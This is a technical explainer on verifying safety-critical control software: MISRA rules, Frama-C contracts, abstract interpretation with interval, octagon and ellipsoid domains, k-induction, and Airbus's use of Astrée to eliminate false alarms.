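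MISRA's ban on recursion is undecidable because a recursive call that never executes doesn't break it, and a checker can't always tell which function a call through a pointer will reach. A stricter version that counts unreachable recursive calls as violations and bans function pointers is decidable, because the checker only has to look for cycles in the call graph. Bagnara and colleagues argue that a rule should be undecidable only when every decidable version would miss violations or restrict programmers too much. They and their colleagues on the standard also consider human reviewers. A powerful analyser may prove that a program sets a variable before every use even when the assignments are scattered through nested loops, but a reviewer could confirm this more easily if a rule required every variable to be initialised where it is declared.

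On a system-safety mailing list, Roderick Chapman complained that the most important MISRA rules are all undecidable, including the ban on undefined behaviour. He argued that missing one violation of that ban undermines all of a tool's other results. Kästner (2022), in *Safety and programming languages*, replied that a sound analyser can still prove such a property for a given program, provided the tool has no fault. Kästner works for AbsInt, which sells Astrée, but his reply is consistent with the definitions of soundness and undecidability. Chapman's complaint applies to the many checkers that are not sound.

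### Contracts

Programmers write contracts to prove that a function computes the right result, not only that it avoids runtime errors. A precondition states what must hold when the function is called, and a postcondition states what the function then guarantees. SPARK provides contracts for Ada, and Frama-C provides them for C. Both tools verify one function at a time. At each call, the tool checks the precondition and then assumes the postcondition without analyzing the called function's body.

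The counter from Cousot and colleagues that could overflow after 248 days is safer if it stops at a limit. Here is a five-line version with a contract in Frama-C's notation:

```
/*@ requires 0 <= n <= 1000;
    ensures  0 <= \result <= 1000; */
int count(int n, int on) {
    if (on == 0)  return 0;
    if (n < 1000) return n + 1;
    return n;
}
```

The tool turns each path into a formula. If the input is off, the result is 0, which is in range. If the input is on and n is below 1,000, the tool must show that n + 1 is at most 1,000 and doesn't overflow. The solver looks for a counterexample, an integer with n < 1000 and n + 1 > 1000, and none exists. On the last path, n is at most 1,000 by the precondition and at least 1,000 because the test n < 1000 failed, so the result is 1,000.

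To prove that the counter always stays in range, the programmer adds the loop invariant 0 ≤ n ≤ 1000 to the control loop. A loop invariant is a statement that is true when the loop starts and that every pass preserves. This one is true at the start because the counter starts at 0, and the contract ensures that every pass preserves it.

Finding an invariant is harder when variables depend on each other. Suppose a program keeps the last eight sensor readings in an array `buf`, with each reading between 0 and 4,095, and stores their total in a 16-bit variable:

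```
sum = sum - buf[i] + x;
buf[i] = x;
i = (i + 1) % 8;
```

The total is at most 8 × 4,095 = 32,760, just below the 16-bit limit of 32,767. However, 0 ≤ `sum` ≤ 32,760 doesn't work as an invariant on its own. If `sum` is 32,760, `buf[i]` is 0 and `x` is 4,095, the new total is 36,855. The invariant allows this state, although the program never reaches it. The programmer has to add that `sum` equals the total of the eight entries, that each entry is between 0 and 4,095, and that `i` is between 0 and 7. Checking the stronger invariant is mechanical, because each pass changes `sum` and the total of the entries by the same amount, `x` − `buf[i]`. Solvers handle such linear formulas well, but they may fail on formulas that multiply variables, and the programmer must then supply intermediate steps.

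### Unit proof at Airbus

Airbus used contracts on the A380 in place of some unit tests, which run one function at a time on chosen inputs. Military Embedded Systems reports that in 2002 the company used Caveat, a predecessor of Frama-C, to prove low-level requirements, which state what individual functions must do. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software*, by Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, reports that Airbus did this for one critical application and that doing so changed only the design phase and unit validation.

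The contract for `count` is too weak to replace tests, since a function that always returned 0 would also satisfy it. A complete contract gives the exact result in every case: 0 when the input is off, n + 1 when it is on and n is below 1,000, and 1,000 otherwise. A proof of this contract covers all 1,001 permitted values of n, while a test of `count(999, 1)` checks only one input. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson, 2017) lists complete behaviours of this kind as the test plan for Caveat at Airbus.

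Unit proof did not replace other kinds of testing. *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software*, an early paper on Caveat, assigns timing and hardware access to integration testing on the final computer. A proof about C source code can't show that the processor is fast enough or that a register responds as expected. It also can't reveal that a low-level requirement is wrong.

### What developers give up

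Under these rules, programmers can't use data structures that grow as needed, recursive algorithms or many libraries. They also spend time rewriting correct code that a tool can't analyze. Ravenscar programs can measure how long a task has run but can't use Ada's standard timers to trigger a response when it overruns, which makes recovery from timing errors harder. Contracts take even more work, because somebody has to write them for every function. Holzmann reports that developers at JPL were reluctant at first but often found that the rules made their code safer, though he gives no figures.

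Control engineers give up less than most programmers by following these rules. The number of sensors and valves is fixed when the machine is designed, so fixed-size arrays are enough, whereas a text editor must handle documents of unpredictable length. Each pass must finish before the next clock tick, so an unbounded loop would be a fault even if no rule forbade it. Major safety standards also require or strongly recommend a restricted language. When a tool generates the code, it can follow most of the rules for the engineers, and some rules serve no purpose. eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C* reports that the 2025 edition moves the guidance on generated code to a separate document, since a rule against confusing the letter l with the digit 1 doesn't matter in code that nobody reads.

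## Abstraction: computing a superset of what a program can do

A programmer who uses contracts has to supply the loop invariant, but an analyser can often compute one by running the program on descriptions of whole sets of states. The descriptions are coarser than the exact sets, so the result is an over-approximation, a set that contains every behaviour the program can have and possibly others. If no behaviour in this set includes a division by zero, the program never divides by zero.

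Such analysers are based on abstract interpretation, which Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, presented as a unified approach to program analyses that had seemed unrelated. The rule of signs is a small example. The signs of −17 and 31 are enough to determine that their product is negative, but not whether their sum is. Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues, in *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation*, point out that an interval for each number is enough to determine the sign of the sum. An analyser therefore has to keep more detail for some questions than for others.

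### Running a program on intervals

This fragment adds up an input, keeps the total between −100 and 100, and then divides:

```
x = 0
repeat for ever:
    read e                      (between -1 and 1)
    x = x + e
    if x > 100 then x = 100
    if x < -100 then x = -100
    y = 1000 / (x + 150)
```

The program's state is the value of x at the start of a pass, because the program reads e and computes y anew in every pass. For a set S of states, let F(S) contain the starting value 0 and every value x can have after one pass that starts from a state in S. Applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, gives {0}, then all numbers from −1 to 1, then −2 to 2, and so on, until the set stops changing at −100 to 100. A set that F leaves unchanged is a **fixpoint** of F, and the smallest fixpoint is exactly the set of reachable states.

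With hundreds of variables, the exact set of reachable states usually has no short description, so an analyser works with an **abstract domain**, a family of sets that it can represent and compute with. The interval domain keeps a lower and an upper bound for each variable. An element a of the domain is a few numbers, and γ(a) is the set of states it represents. This set may include states that never occur. If a program can reach only the states (x, y) = (1, 2) and (3, 7), the tightest intervals are [1, 3] for x and [2, 7] for y, which also allow (1, 7).

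Each kind of statement has a **transfer function**, which computes the statement's effect on an abstract element. For addition it is

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d].

Suppose x lies in [90, 100] at the start of a pass. Adding e gives [89, 101]. The part above 100 enters the first `if`, which turns it into [100, 100], and the rest, [89, 100], skips it. Where the two paths meet, the analyser takes the **join** of the two intervals, the smallest interval that contains both, which is [89, 100]. The second `if` leaves this unchanged.

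The join can lose information. If one branch sets a variable to −1 and the other sets it to 1, the join is [−1, 1]. A later division by that variable raises a false alarm because the interval includes zero.

### The soundness condition

Write F♯(a) for the abstract counterpart of F: the join of the starting interval [0, 0] with the result of running one pass on a. The analysis is sound if, for every abstract element a,

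F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F♯(a)).

The abstract pass may produce extra states, but it must include every state that the real pass can produce. The analyser's designers prove this for each transfer function and for the join. For interval addition, the proof is that if x is between a and b, and e is between c and d, then x + e is between a + c and b + d.

Now suppose the analyser finds an element a for which F♯(a) lies inside a. Then

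F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F♯(a)) ⊆ γ(a).

Soundness gives the first inclusion, and the analyser has checked the second. F(γ(a)) includes the starting states and every state that one pass can reach from γ(a), so γ(a) contains the starting states and no pass leaves it. Such a set is an **inductive invariant**. Every run starts in it and stays there, however long the run lasts.

This argument doesn't depend on how the analyser found a, so the analyser may guess, provided it then checks the guess. It may also find an inductive invariant that is too large to be useful. For example, the set of all conceivable states is an inductive invariant of every program, but it can't be used to prove that a program avoids any of them.

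### Widening and narrowing

For the fragment above, applying F♯ over and over would reach [−100, 100] after about a hundred rounds. If the input lay between −0.001 and 0.001, it would take about 100,000 rounds, and without the two `if` statements it would never end. Analysers therefore speed up the search with **widening**, which compares two successive intervals and extrapolates. The simplest version keeps each bound that has held steady and moves each bound that has grown to infinity:

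- the analyser starts with [0, 0];
- one abstract pass gives [−1, 1], and both bounds have grown, so widening gives (−∞, ∞);
- another pass gives [−100, 100], which lies inside (−∞, ∞), so the search stops.

The analyser now has an inductive invariant, but the invariant puts no bound on x. The analyser can already prove the division safe, because it comes after the two `if` statements in the same pass. Without a bound on x, the analyser cannot rule out overflow in the addition x + e, so it would raise a false alarm there.

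**Narrowing** recovers the lost precision. Every reachable state lies in both γ(a) and γ(F♯(a)), so the analyser can replace the infinite bounds of a with the finite bounds of F♯(a). This gives [−100, 100], and one more pass confirms that it is stable. The sum x + e now lies in [−101, 101], the divisor x + 150 lies in [50, 250], and y lies in [4, 20], so no alarm remains. In this case, [−100, 100] is exactly the set of reachable states.

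Narrowing also needs a stopping rule, because the intervals could keep shrinking forever, as in Bertrane and colleagues' example of [0, ∞), [1, ∞), [2, ∞), and so on. Their rule refines only infinite bounds, so each bound changes at most once.

Narrowing can't always undo a widening. Suppose each pass replaces x with 0.9x + e, where e is between 0 and 1. Starting from 0, x never exceeds 10, but simple widening gives [0, ∞), and another pass leaves that interval unchanged. Astrée therefore widens through a list of thresholds, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, before using infinity. The interval [0, 100] is stable because a pass gives at most 0.9 × 100 + 1 = 91, and further passes can tighten it.

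An analyser could avoid widening by allowing only a finite list of intervals, but it would fail on programs that are easy to verify. Bertrane and colleagues consider a loop that counts from 0 up to a constant n. Each value of n needs its own interval [0, n], so any finite list gives the exact answer for only finitely many of these programs. With all intervals available, widening and narrowing find [0, n] for every n.

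### Keeping track of differences

Intervals describe each variable separately, which is too coarse for code like this, where x lies in [−100, 100]:

```
y = x
z = 100 / (x - y + 1)
```

The divisor is always 1, but the interval domain records only that x and y both lie in [−100, 100], so it puts the divisor between −100 − 100 + 1 = −199 and 100 + 100 + 1 = 201. This range includes zero, so the analyser raises a false alarm. Few programmers would write such code by hand, but *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* reports that code generators produce similar code, which copies a variable and then subtracts the copy from the original.

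*The octagon abstract domain* (Miné, 2006) describes a domain that can handle this code. It keeps constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c, where x and y are any two variables and the analyser works out the constant c. With two variables, these constraints enclose a shape with at most eight sides, hence the name. After `y = x`, the domain records x − y ≤ 0 and y − x ≤ 0, which together imply that x − y + 1 is exactly 1.

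The octagon domain combines constraints by finding shortest paths. It represents each constraint v − u ≤ c as an arrow from u to v with length c. If x − y ≤ 3 and y − z ≤ −5, the path from z through y to x has length −2, so x − z ≤ −2. If a loop of arrows has negative total length, no state satisfies the constraints. To handle sums as well as differences, the domain gives each variable x a second variable that stands for −x. It stores the lengths in a matrix adapted from the one that timed-automata tools use for zones.

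Octagons can also describe relations that no single statement sets up. In an example from Miné, x counts down from 10 and y counts some event that may or may not happen on each pass:

```
x = 10;  y = 0
while x >= 0:
    x = x - 1
    if the event happened then y = y + 1
```

The loop runs eleven times, so y ends at 11 or less. Interval analysis can't prove this, because widening raises the upper bound of y to infinity and no test on y makes it finite again. Analysis with the octagon domain infers that x + y ≤ 10 is true at the start and stays true after every pass, since x falls by 1 and y rises by at most 1. When the loop ends, x is −1, so y is at most 11.

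Cousot and colleagues give the example of a rate limiter. Its output follows an input x between −128 and 128, but moves by at most d per pass, where d is between 0 and 16. If s is the previous output and r = x − s is the remaining distance, the program sets the new output to s + d when r ≥ d. With intervals alone, an old output of up to M allows a new one of up to M + 16, whatever M is, so no finite bound is stable. The octagon domain can record r + s ≤ 128, though not the exact relation r = x − s, which involves three variables. When r ≥ d ≥ 0, this bound implies s ≤ 128 and therefore s + d ≤ 144. The same argument works for negative values, so [−144, 144] is stable. The true range is [−128, 128]. Astrée, after widening to a threshold, computes [−261, 261], which is loose but still rules out an overflow.

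An octagon over n variables needs memory proportional to n² and time proportional to n³ for each operation. General polyhedra, which allow any linear inequality, take exponential time in practice. Even octagons are too slow for a flight-control program with 10,000 variables, because one operation would take about 10^12 steps. Astrée therefore only relates variables within small packs, typically of three or four that the code uses together. The number of packs grows in proportion to the length of the program, and so do the total time and memory.

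### A digital filter

Digital filters, such as the smoothing filter written in Lustre, need a different kind of domain. This one computes its output from the latest input and its last two outputs, s and r:

```
s = 0;  r = 0
repeat for ever:
    read e                      (between -1 and 1)
    t = 1.5*s - 0.7*r + e
    r = s
    s = t
```

The output is a weighted sum of all past inputs, with weights 1, 1.5, 1.55, 1.275, 0.8275 and so on, which oscillate between positive and negative as they shrink toward zero. Their absolute values add up to about 9.27, so the output never exceeds that.

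The interval domain finds no bound. If |s| ≤ A and |r| ≤ B, the smallest upper bound it can derive for the next output is 1.5A + 0.7B + 1. The bounds on successive passes are 1, 2.5, 5.45 and 10.925, and the tenth is above 500. As Cousot and colleagues note, supplying the true bound doesn't help. That bound is not inductive, because the box |s| ≤ 9.28, |r| ≤ 9.28 contains every reachable state but also contains s = 9.28, r = −9.28, from which the next output can be 21.4. The filter never reaches that corner, but intervals can't express this.

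Each pass of the filter rotates the set of possible pairs (s, r) a little and shrinks it. When the analyser does this to a box, a corner of the rotated box sticks out of the original even though the box has shrunk. *Avionic Software Verification by Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2007) states that filters of this type have no stable interval or octagon, and that the simplest stable shape is an ellipse. Feret built an abstract domain from such ellipses in *Static Analysis of Digital Filters*.

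For this filter, the ellipses are the curves on which the following quantity is constant:

Q = s² − 1.5sr + 0.7r².

Let Q′ be its value after one pass. Substituting s′ = 1.5s − 0.7r + e and r′ = s, then collecting terms, gives

Q′ = 0.7Q + e(1.5s − 1.4r) + e².

The bracket can't be large when Q is small, because

(1.5s − 1.4r)² = 2.8Q − 0.55s² ≤ 2.8Q,

so |1.5s − 1.4r| ≤ 2√(0.7Q). Since |e| ≤ 1,

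Q′ ≤ 0.7Q + 2√(0.7Q) + 1 = (√0.7 · √Q + 1)²,

and therefore √Q′ ≤ √0.7 · √Q + 1.

Since √0.7 is about 0.837, each pass shrinks √Q by about 16% and then adds at most 1. The two effects balance at √Q = 1 / (1 − √0.7) ≈ 6.122. The set of states with √Q ≤ 6.13 contains the starting state, where Q = 0, and no pass leaves it, since 0.837 × 6.13 + 1 is just over 6.13 only because of rounding; with √0.7 = 0.83666 the result is 6.129. This set is therefore an inductive invariant. To get a bound on the output, rewrite Q as

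Q = 0.7(r − (15/14)s)² + (11/56)s².

Both terms are at least zero, so s² ≤ (56/11)Q and |s| ≤ 2.257 × 6.13, which is less than 13.9.

Feret had to find the shape of the inequality by hand, but the analyser does the rest. For an assignment of the form s′ = as + br + (something bounded), it reads a and b from the code and checks that a² + 4b is negative. Here a² + 4b = 2.25 − 2.8 = −0.55. To find how large the ellipse must be, the analyser takes a candidate size from a formula like 1 / (1 − √0.7), enlarges it slightly and tests it. A mistake in that formula could make the analysis less precise but not unsound, because the analyser accepts an ellipse only after checking that it is stable. On a control program of 132,000 lines, this domain reduced the number of warnings from 639 to 10.

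The bound of 13.9 is about one and a half times the true maximum, and the gap can be much wider. Feret (2022), in lecture slides also titled *Static Analysis of Digital Filters*, analyzes a filter with the same coefficients, 1.5 and −0.7, but a more typical input term, 0.5 times the latest input minus 0.7 times the previous one plus 0.4 times the one before that. The ellipse domain treats this combination as a single unknown of size up to 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.6, and bounds the output by 22.111. But each input enters the sum on three successive passes, with different signs, so its effects largely cancel. A refined domain computes the contribution of the most recent inputs exactly and uses an ellipse only for the small remainder, which proves a bound of 1.41824.

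*A Generic Ellipsoid Abstract Domain for Linear Time Invariant Systems*, by Roux, Jobredeaux and colleagues, presents a domain of ellipses for linear controllers in general, since Feret's domain covers only a specific class. A large program needs only a few ellipses. According to Cousot, Astrée's invariant for the main loop of an A340 flight-control program filled a text file of more than 4.5 megabytes and contained 9,600 general interval bounds, about 38,000 octagon constraints and only 60 ellipses.

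### Rounding errors

The derivation above uses exact real numbers, but the program uses floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of digits. As a result, (x + y) + z can differ from x + (y + z), and an analyser that ignored the rounding would be unsound.

Astrée treats each floating-point operation as an exact operation plus an unknown error of limited size. The computed value of x + y becomes x + y + ε, where

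|ε| ≤ ε_rel · |x + y| + ε_abs.

For 32-bit numbers, a relative error ε_rel of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ covers every rounding direction the processor might use. The absolute error ε_abs is tiny and only matters near zero. After this step, the analyser can use ordinary algebra again. The analyser also computes in floating point, so it rounds its lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

For the filter, the errors add a little to the coefficients and a little to the input. Suppose the computed output differs from the exact one by at most ε₁|s| + ε₂|r|, plus a small constant that the input bound m absorbs. Feret proves that

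√Q′ ≤ (√0.7 + δ) · √Q + m, where δ = 2(ε₂ + ε₁√0.7) / √0.55.

The values ε₁ = ε₂ = 10⁻⁶ and m = 1.000001 are generous for 32-bit arithmetic. They give a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ and raise the limit on |s| from 13.8135 to 13.8140. Rounding has little effect here because the filter shrinks old errors along with old outputs.

Some computations don't shrink their errors. Bertrane and colleagues mention generated code that divides a variable by a constant at the start of each pass and multiplies it by the same constant at the end. In exact arithmetic the variable never changes, but with rounding it may grow by a factor of up to about 1 + 10⁻⁷ on every pass, so no finite interval is stable. Astrée has a separate domain that bounds such a variable as a function of the number of clock ticks. Over the 3,600,000 ticks of a ten-hour run, the variable grows by a factor of at most (1 + 10⁻⁷)^3,600,000 ≈ 1.43,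 far too little to cause an overflow.

### Induction over several passes

A property that is true but not inductive may still yield to **k-induction**, which tools for synchronous programs use to avoid enumerating every state. The method has two parts, both of which a tool can give to a solver:

- the property holds at the start of each of the first k passes;
- whenever it has held at the start of k passes in a row, from any state whatever, it holds at the start of the next pass.

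With k = 1 this is ordinary induction. The method is sound for any k. If the property ever failed, its first failure would come after the first k passes, because the first part proves that the property holds in those. The property would then have held for k passes in a row just before the failure, and the second part proves that it can't fail on the next pass. The method is incomplete because a true property may fail the second part for every k.

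Consider a program that steps through the first four entries of a table with five entries, numbered 0 to 4:

```
n = 0
repeat for ever:
    v = table[n]
    if n = 3 then n = 0 else n = n + 1
```

The reads are in range if 0 ≤ n ≤ 4. Ordinary induction can't prove that this bound always holds, because n = 4 satisfies it and leads to n = 5. The program never reaches n = 4, but the bound doesn't exclude it. k-induction with k = 2 succeeds, because a counterexample would need an earlier pass that ended with n = 4, and there is none, since the program resets n when n is 3.

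Now suppose the program advances n only when an input `go` is on. The property is still true, but k-induction fails for every k because the solver can start at n = 4, keep `go` off for as many passes as necessary, and then switch it on. Strengthening the property to 0 ≤ n ≤ 3 fixes this. The stronger property implies the original and is inductive with k = 1, because n = 3 leads to 3 or 0 and smaller values rise by at most 1. Tools can also rule out this counterexample by requiring all the states in the sequence to be different. That makes the method complete for finite-state programs, but the required k may be as large as the number of states.

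For the digital filter, k-induction can prove |s| ≤ 14 without an ellipse. Ordinary induction fails, since s = 14 and r = −14 lead to an output of up to 30.8 + 1 = 31.8. But consider seven outputs in a row, s₁ to s₇, all between −14 and 14. Writing out the filter's equation six times gives the next output in terms of the first two:

s₈ ≈ −0.056s₂ − 0.244s₁ + (a weighted sum of six inputs).

The input weights add up to about 6.50, so |s₈| is at most 0.300 × 14 + 6.50 ≈ 10.7. The property holds with k = 7, at least in exact arithmetic, and every step is a linear inequality that a solver can check.

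But the solver's formula contains a copy of the loop body for each pass, and someone has to propose the bound of 14 first. An abstract interpreter finds bounds by itself, so tools can combine the two methods. In the table program, an interval analysis with 3 as a threshold widens [0, 1] to [0, 3] and finds that interval stable, with or without the `go` input. Staying within [0, 3] is the stronger property that k-induction needs.

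## False alarms and how they are removed

Adding Feret's ellipses to the analyser removed more than 600 warnings from the analysis of one control program. No set of such additions can remove every false alarm for every program. This limit follows from Rice's theorem, and Cousot and colleagues prove a version of that theorem for analysers.

### Rice's theorem for analysers

A verifier checks a property that someone supplies, whereas an analyser has to find one. To define the task, Cousot and colleagues fix a set of assertions, such as all statements of the form "if the program finishes, its output lies between c and d". An analyser takes any program P, always finishes, and returns one assertion from the set. Then:

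- the analyser is sound if P always satisfies the assertion it returns;
- it is **precise** if it is sound and the returned assertion implies every assertion in the set that P satisfies.

The theorem covers assertions about what a program outputs for each input. By this theorem, a sound analyser is precise for a set of such assertions only if the set is trivial, meaning that each assertion in it holds for all programs or for none.

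The proof uses a precise analyser to decide whether a program P satisfies any given assertion a from the set. The procedure runs the analyser on P and checks whether the assertion it returns implies a. If it does, P satisfies a, because the analyser is sound. If it doesn't, P violates a, because a precise analyser's answer implies every assertion in the set that P satisfies. Both steps always finish, so the procedure decides a for every program. By Rice's theorem, that is possible only if a holds for all programs or for none.

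Suppose an interval analyser examines a program that simulates a machine M on input w and then outputs 5. The tightest correct interval for the output is [5, 5] if M halts, and the empty interval if M never halts, because the program then has no output. A sound analyser can return [5, 5] in both cases. A precise one would have to return the empty interval exactly when M runs forever, which would solve the halting problem.

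Cousot and colleagues also prove that finding an assertion can be harder than checking one. For any given n, a verifier can check whether a program finishes on input 0 within n steps by running it for n steps. An equally powerful analyser would have to find the smallest such n or report that none exists, which again means solving the halting problem. If the set of assertions is finite, an analyser can match any reasonable verifier by trying every assertion.

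### Why zero false alarms is still possible

The theorem rules out an analyser that is precise on every program, but not one that is precise on a chosen program. Suppose an analyser returns a weak assertion for some program Q, although a stronger assertion b is true. A new analyser could compare its input with the text of Q, return b if they match, and otherwise do what the old one did. It would still be sound and always finish. Cousot and colleagues use this patch to prove that no best analyser exists for a nontrivial set of assertions, since the patch can improve any candidate.

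Applying the same patch repeatedly would remove the false alarms from any finite list of programs, but this is useless in practice because somebody must already know b. Designers instead add an abstract domain or a better widening rule, which derives the stronger assertion from the code and works for many similar programs.

An analyser can also remove false alarms without being fully precise. In the earlier fragment that divides 1,000 by x + 150, the true range of x is [−100, 100]. An analyser that computed the wider range [−120, 120] would place the divisor in [30, 270], which excludes zero, so it would raise no alarm.

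### The programs Astrée handles

Astrée's designers built it for one family of programs, synchronous control code in C without recursion or dynamic memory allocation. According to *AstréeA*, a paper on the tool's successor for concurrent programs, they began with a fast but coarse interval analyser. They then added abstractions one at a time, each to remove a large group of related false alarms, until they reached the precision they wanted.

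Two engineers at Airbus describe what sets these programs apart. As Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, explain, the order in which the tasks run is fixed at design time, so no task interrupts another. A code generator assembles each program from small library components, so its `if` statements are short and local. A program therefore often stores the result of a test in a Boolean variable and uses it much later:

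```
B = (X == 0)
...
if not B then Y = 1 / X
```

If X is an unsigned integer, an interval analysis gives it the range from 0 to the largest such integer. The later test checks only B, so it doesn't narrow that range, and the analyser raises a false alarm. Astrée can keep separate ranges for X when B is true and when B is false. When B is false, X is at least 1, so the division is safe. But the control programs contain thousands of Booleans, so Astrée tracks these links only within small groups of variables, as it does with octagons.

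The first major result was the A340 proof of 2003. École Normale Supérieure reports that Astrée analysed the program's 132,000 lines in 80 minutes on an ordinary PC, using 300 megabytes of memory, and raised no false alarms. It says general-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even a rate of 1% would give 1,000 false alarms on a program with 100,000 operations.

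The developers began extending Astrée to the A380 in January 2004, and Airbus was using it by the end of that year, before the aircraft's first flight in April 2005. Monniaux and Miné report in *Verification of Control System Software* that Astrée analysed the A380's fly-by-wire code in 14 hours with no false alarms. According to AbsInt, Astrée proved in 2008 that a C version of the docking software for the Jules Verne cargo spacecraft was free of runtime errors. The proof applies to the spacecraft's flight software only if that software behaves like the C version.

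These reports come from people who built or sell Astrée, and they contain little about the effort needed to reach zero false alarms. The engineers at Airbus give a fuller account.

### From 467 alarms to none

Delmas and Souyris, in *Astrée*, analysed a control program of about 200,000 lines with more than 10,000 global variables. Each run took about six hours. The number of alarms fell as follows:

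| Stage | Alarms |
|---|---|
| First run | 467 |
| After halving the frequency of widening | 327 |
| After splitting cases in an interpolation function | 11 |
| After dealing with the remaining alarms | 0 |

The engineers first studied alarms in functions the program calls from many places and alarms early in the flow of data, because one imprecise result can cause many more alarms further on. For each alarm, they worked backwards through the block diagram, labelling every signal with the interval Astrée had computed for it, until they found an unexplained jump in the interval's size.

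They then copied the suspect code into a small test program with the same input ranges, where an experiment takes far less than six hours. If a change removed the alarm there, they made the same change in the full program. Occasionally an alarm disappears just because the engineer has removed the code from its context. Delmas and Souyris treat this as a sign, but not proof, that the alarm is probably false.

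### An overflow traced to its cause

One of the 467 alarms warned that a subtraction might overflow the range of floating-point numbers, about ±3.4 × 10^38. The engineers traced the alarm back to two uses of a component called SYNC, one feeding the other. The input to the first lay between about −4,967 and 6,738, but Astrée computed an output range of −1,000,000 to 1,418,510, some 200 times as wide. The range it computed for the output of the second SYNC covered every floating-point number.

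The code of SYNC switches from one signal to another without a jump. At the switch, it stores the gap between the new signal and the current output. It then fades out the gap over 17 passes, in equal steps. Let I be the largest size of either signal, and M the largest size of the output so far. The stored gap is at most I + M, and 16/17 of it remains on the next pass, so the new output is at most

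I + (16/17)(I + M).

This bound is stable when M = 33I, so the interval domain can bound the output. But each round of the analysis covers only one seventeenth of the remaining distance to 33I. If the analyser widens too soon, the bound jumps far beyond 33I.

None of Astrée's settings at the time could fix this, so the engineers sent the small test program to the developers. The developers found that the tool was widening too often and added an option to make it widen less often. With half as many widening steps, every alarm related to SYNC disappeared, and the total fell to 327.

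### A division that needs separate cases

Many of the remaining alarms came from a function that interpolates between table entries and divides by the difference between two neighbouring ones. Suppose the entries are 0, 5, 15 and 30, and the function uses entries r and r + 1. If the analyser treats all values of r together, it places the lower entry in [0, 15] and the upper one in [5, 30]. It computes their difference as [5 − 15, 30 − 0] = [−10, 30], which includes zero.

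If the analyser instead analyses r = 0, 1 and 2 separately, it gets differences of exactly 5, 10 and 15. The engineers added a directive that makes Astrée split the analysis this way, but only within that function, since splitting everywhere would take too long. The directive can't make the analysis unsound, because it only determines which cases are separated, and Astrée still analyses all of them. Adding the directive removed the alarms in the function and many others that depended on the function's results, leaving 11.

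The two Airbus papers describe two of these 11 alarms in detail, and both were genuine. The first was a possible division by zero. In simplified form, the code was:

```
if p < 25 or q < 25 then s = 9216
else s = 460800 / (p + q)
```

The divisor could be zero, although it appears to be at least 50. The inputs p and q can change at any moment, and the program reads them once for the test and again for the division. Both could be large at the first reading and zero at the second. Copying them into ordinary variables before the test would prevent this.

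The other alarm concerned the sum of two hexadecimal constants. The program stored the result, 3,090,427,953, in a signed 32-bit variable, which can hold at most 2,147,483,647. The C standard leaves the outcome to the compiler. Most compilers would store −1,204,539,343, which is probably what the programmer wanted, but others could do something else. Souyris and Delmas suggest rewriting the first number so that the sum stays within range.

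Engineers have to examine every alarm because a genuine one can hide others. Suppose X lies between 0 and 10, and a program computes 1/X on two successive lines. Astrée raises an alarm only on the first line, because it assumes that the program stops if X is zero there. An engineer who dismissed this alarm would also miss the possible division by zero on the second line.

### Help from the tool's developers

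Delmas and Souyris also analysed a program that converts messages between formats, which is at the edge of the family of programs Astrée was designed for. It has a table of 52 entries, each giving the start position and length of a section of a longer list. Start positions run up to 1,117 and lengths up to 342. Astrée combined the two ranges and calculated that the program could read as far as position 1,117 + 341 = 1,458. The list contains only filler values after position 1,118, so Astrée raised an alarm about an invalid value.

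The alarm was false because entries with late start positions have short lengths. The engineers made Astrée consider the 52 entries separately, which let it derive that the start position plus the length is at most 1,119. However, the alarm remained until the developers improved how the interval and octagon domains exchange information.

Removing every false alarm therefore required work from the analyser's developers as well as its users. Delmas and Souyris conclude that a customer must give the supplier detailed information about its programs and representative examples, and that the supplier must be ready to add abstract domains when the programs change. This arrangement suits an aircraft manufacturer, which maintains one program for decades, better than a company with hundreds of small programs.

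### Alarms that remained in concurrent code

The AstréeA project applied the same approach to asynchronous programs, whose tasks run in parallel. Airbus supplied a typical program of 1.6 million lines, about twelve times as long as the A340 program. After four years the prototype could analyse all of it but still raised many alarms, according to *Static Analysis of Embedded Asynchronous Real-Time Software*, a project summary from the French research funding agency ANR.

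Concurrent tasks are difficult to analyse partly because their steps can occur in so many orders. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such tasks in about 5.5 trillion. An analyser can avoid listing these orders by recording, for each shared variable, all the values that any task might write to it. This is sound, but it discards the relationships between variables. Suppose one task repeatedly picks a number r from 0 to 100 and sets `low` to r and `high` to r + 10. Another task divides by `high - low`, and a lock prevents it from running halfway through an update. The difference is always 10, but the separate ranges are [0, 100] and [10, 110], which allow any difference from −90 to 110, including 0, so the analyser raises a false alarm for division by zero.

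Ignoring task priorities is a second source of false alarms. Suppose an urgent task checks that n is not zero and then divides by n, while a less urgent task sometimes sets n to zero. If they share a processor that always runs the more urgent task first, the less urgent task can't interrupt the urgent one between the check and the division. An analyser that ignores priorities must assume that it can, so it falsely warns of a division by zero.

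ANR lists both problems among the improvements that AstréeA needed, along with better handling of variables that can change at any time and of data structures that grow and shrink, such as linked lists. *Towards an industrial use of sound static analysis* (Miné and Delmas, 2015) said that industry was using sound analysers for sequential C programs but not for concurrent ones. That has since changed somewhat, and AbsInt now lists a fan manufacturer, ebm-papst, that uses Astrée on interrupt-driven motor software.

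### Overestimated running times

An analyser can also give a bound that is too high, which has much the same effect as a false alarm. AbsInt's tool aiT proves an upper bound on a program's worst-case execution time. On a modern processor, this time depends on the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Suppose a pass through the control loop reads memory 1,000 times, and each read takes 1 cycle if the data are in the cache and 20 cycles if not. If at most 40 reads can miss the cache, the reads take at most 960 + 40 × 20 = 1,760 cycles. An analyser that can guarantee only 900 hits must assume 100 misses, so its bound is 900 + 100 × 20 = 2,900 cycles.

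If the deadline is 3,000 cycles, the overestimate does no harm. If the deadline is 2,500, the analyser can't prove that the program meets it, although the program always does.

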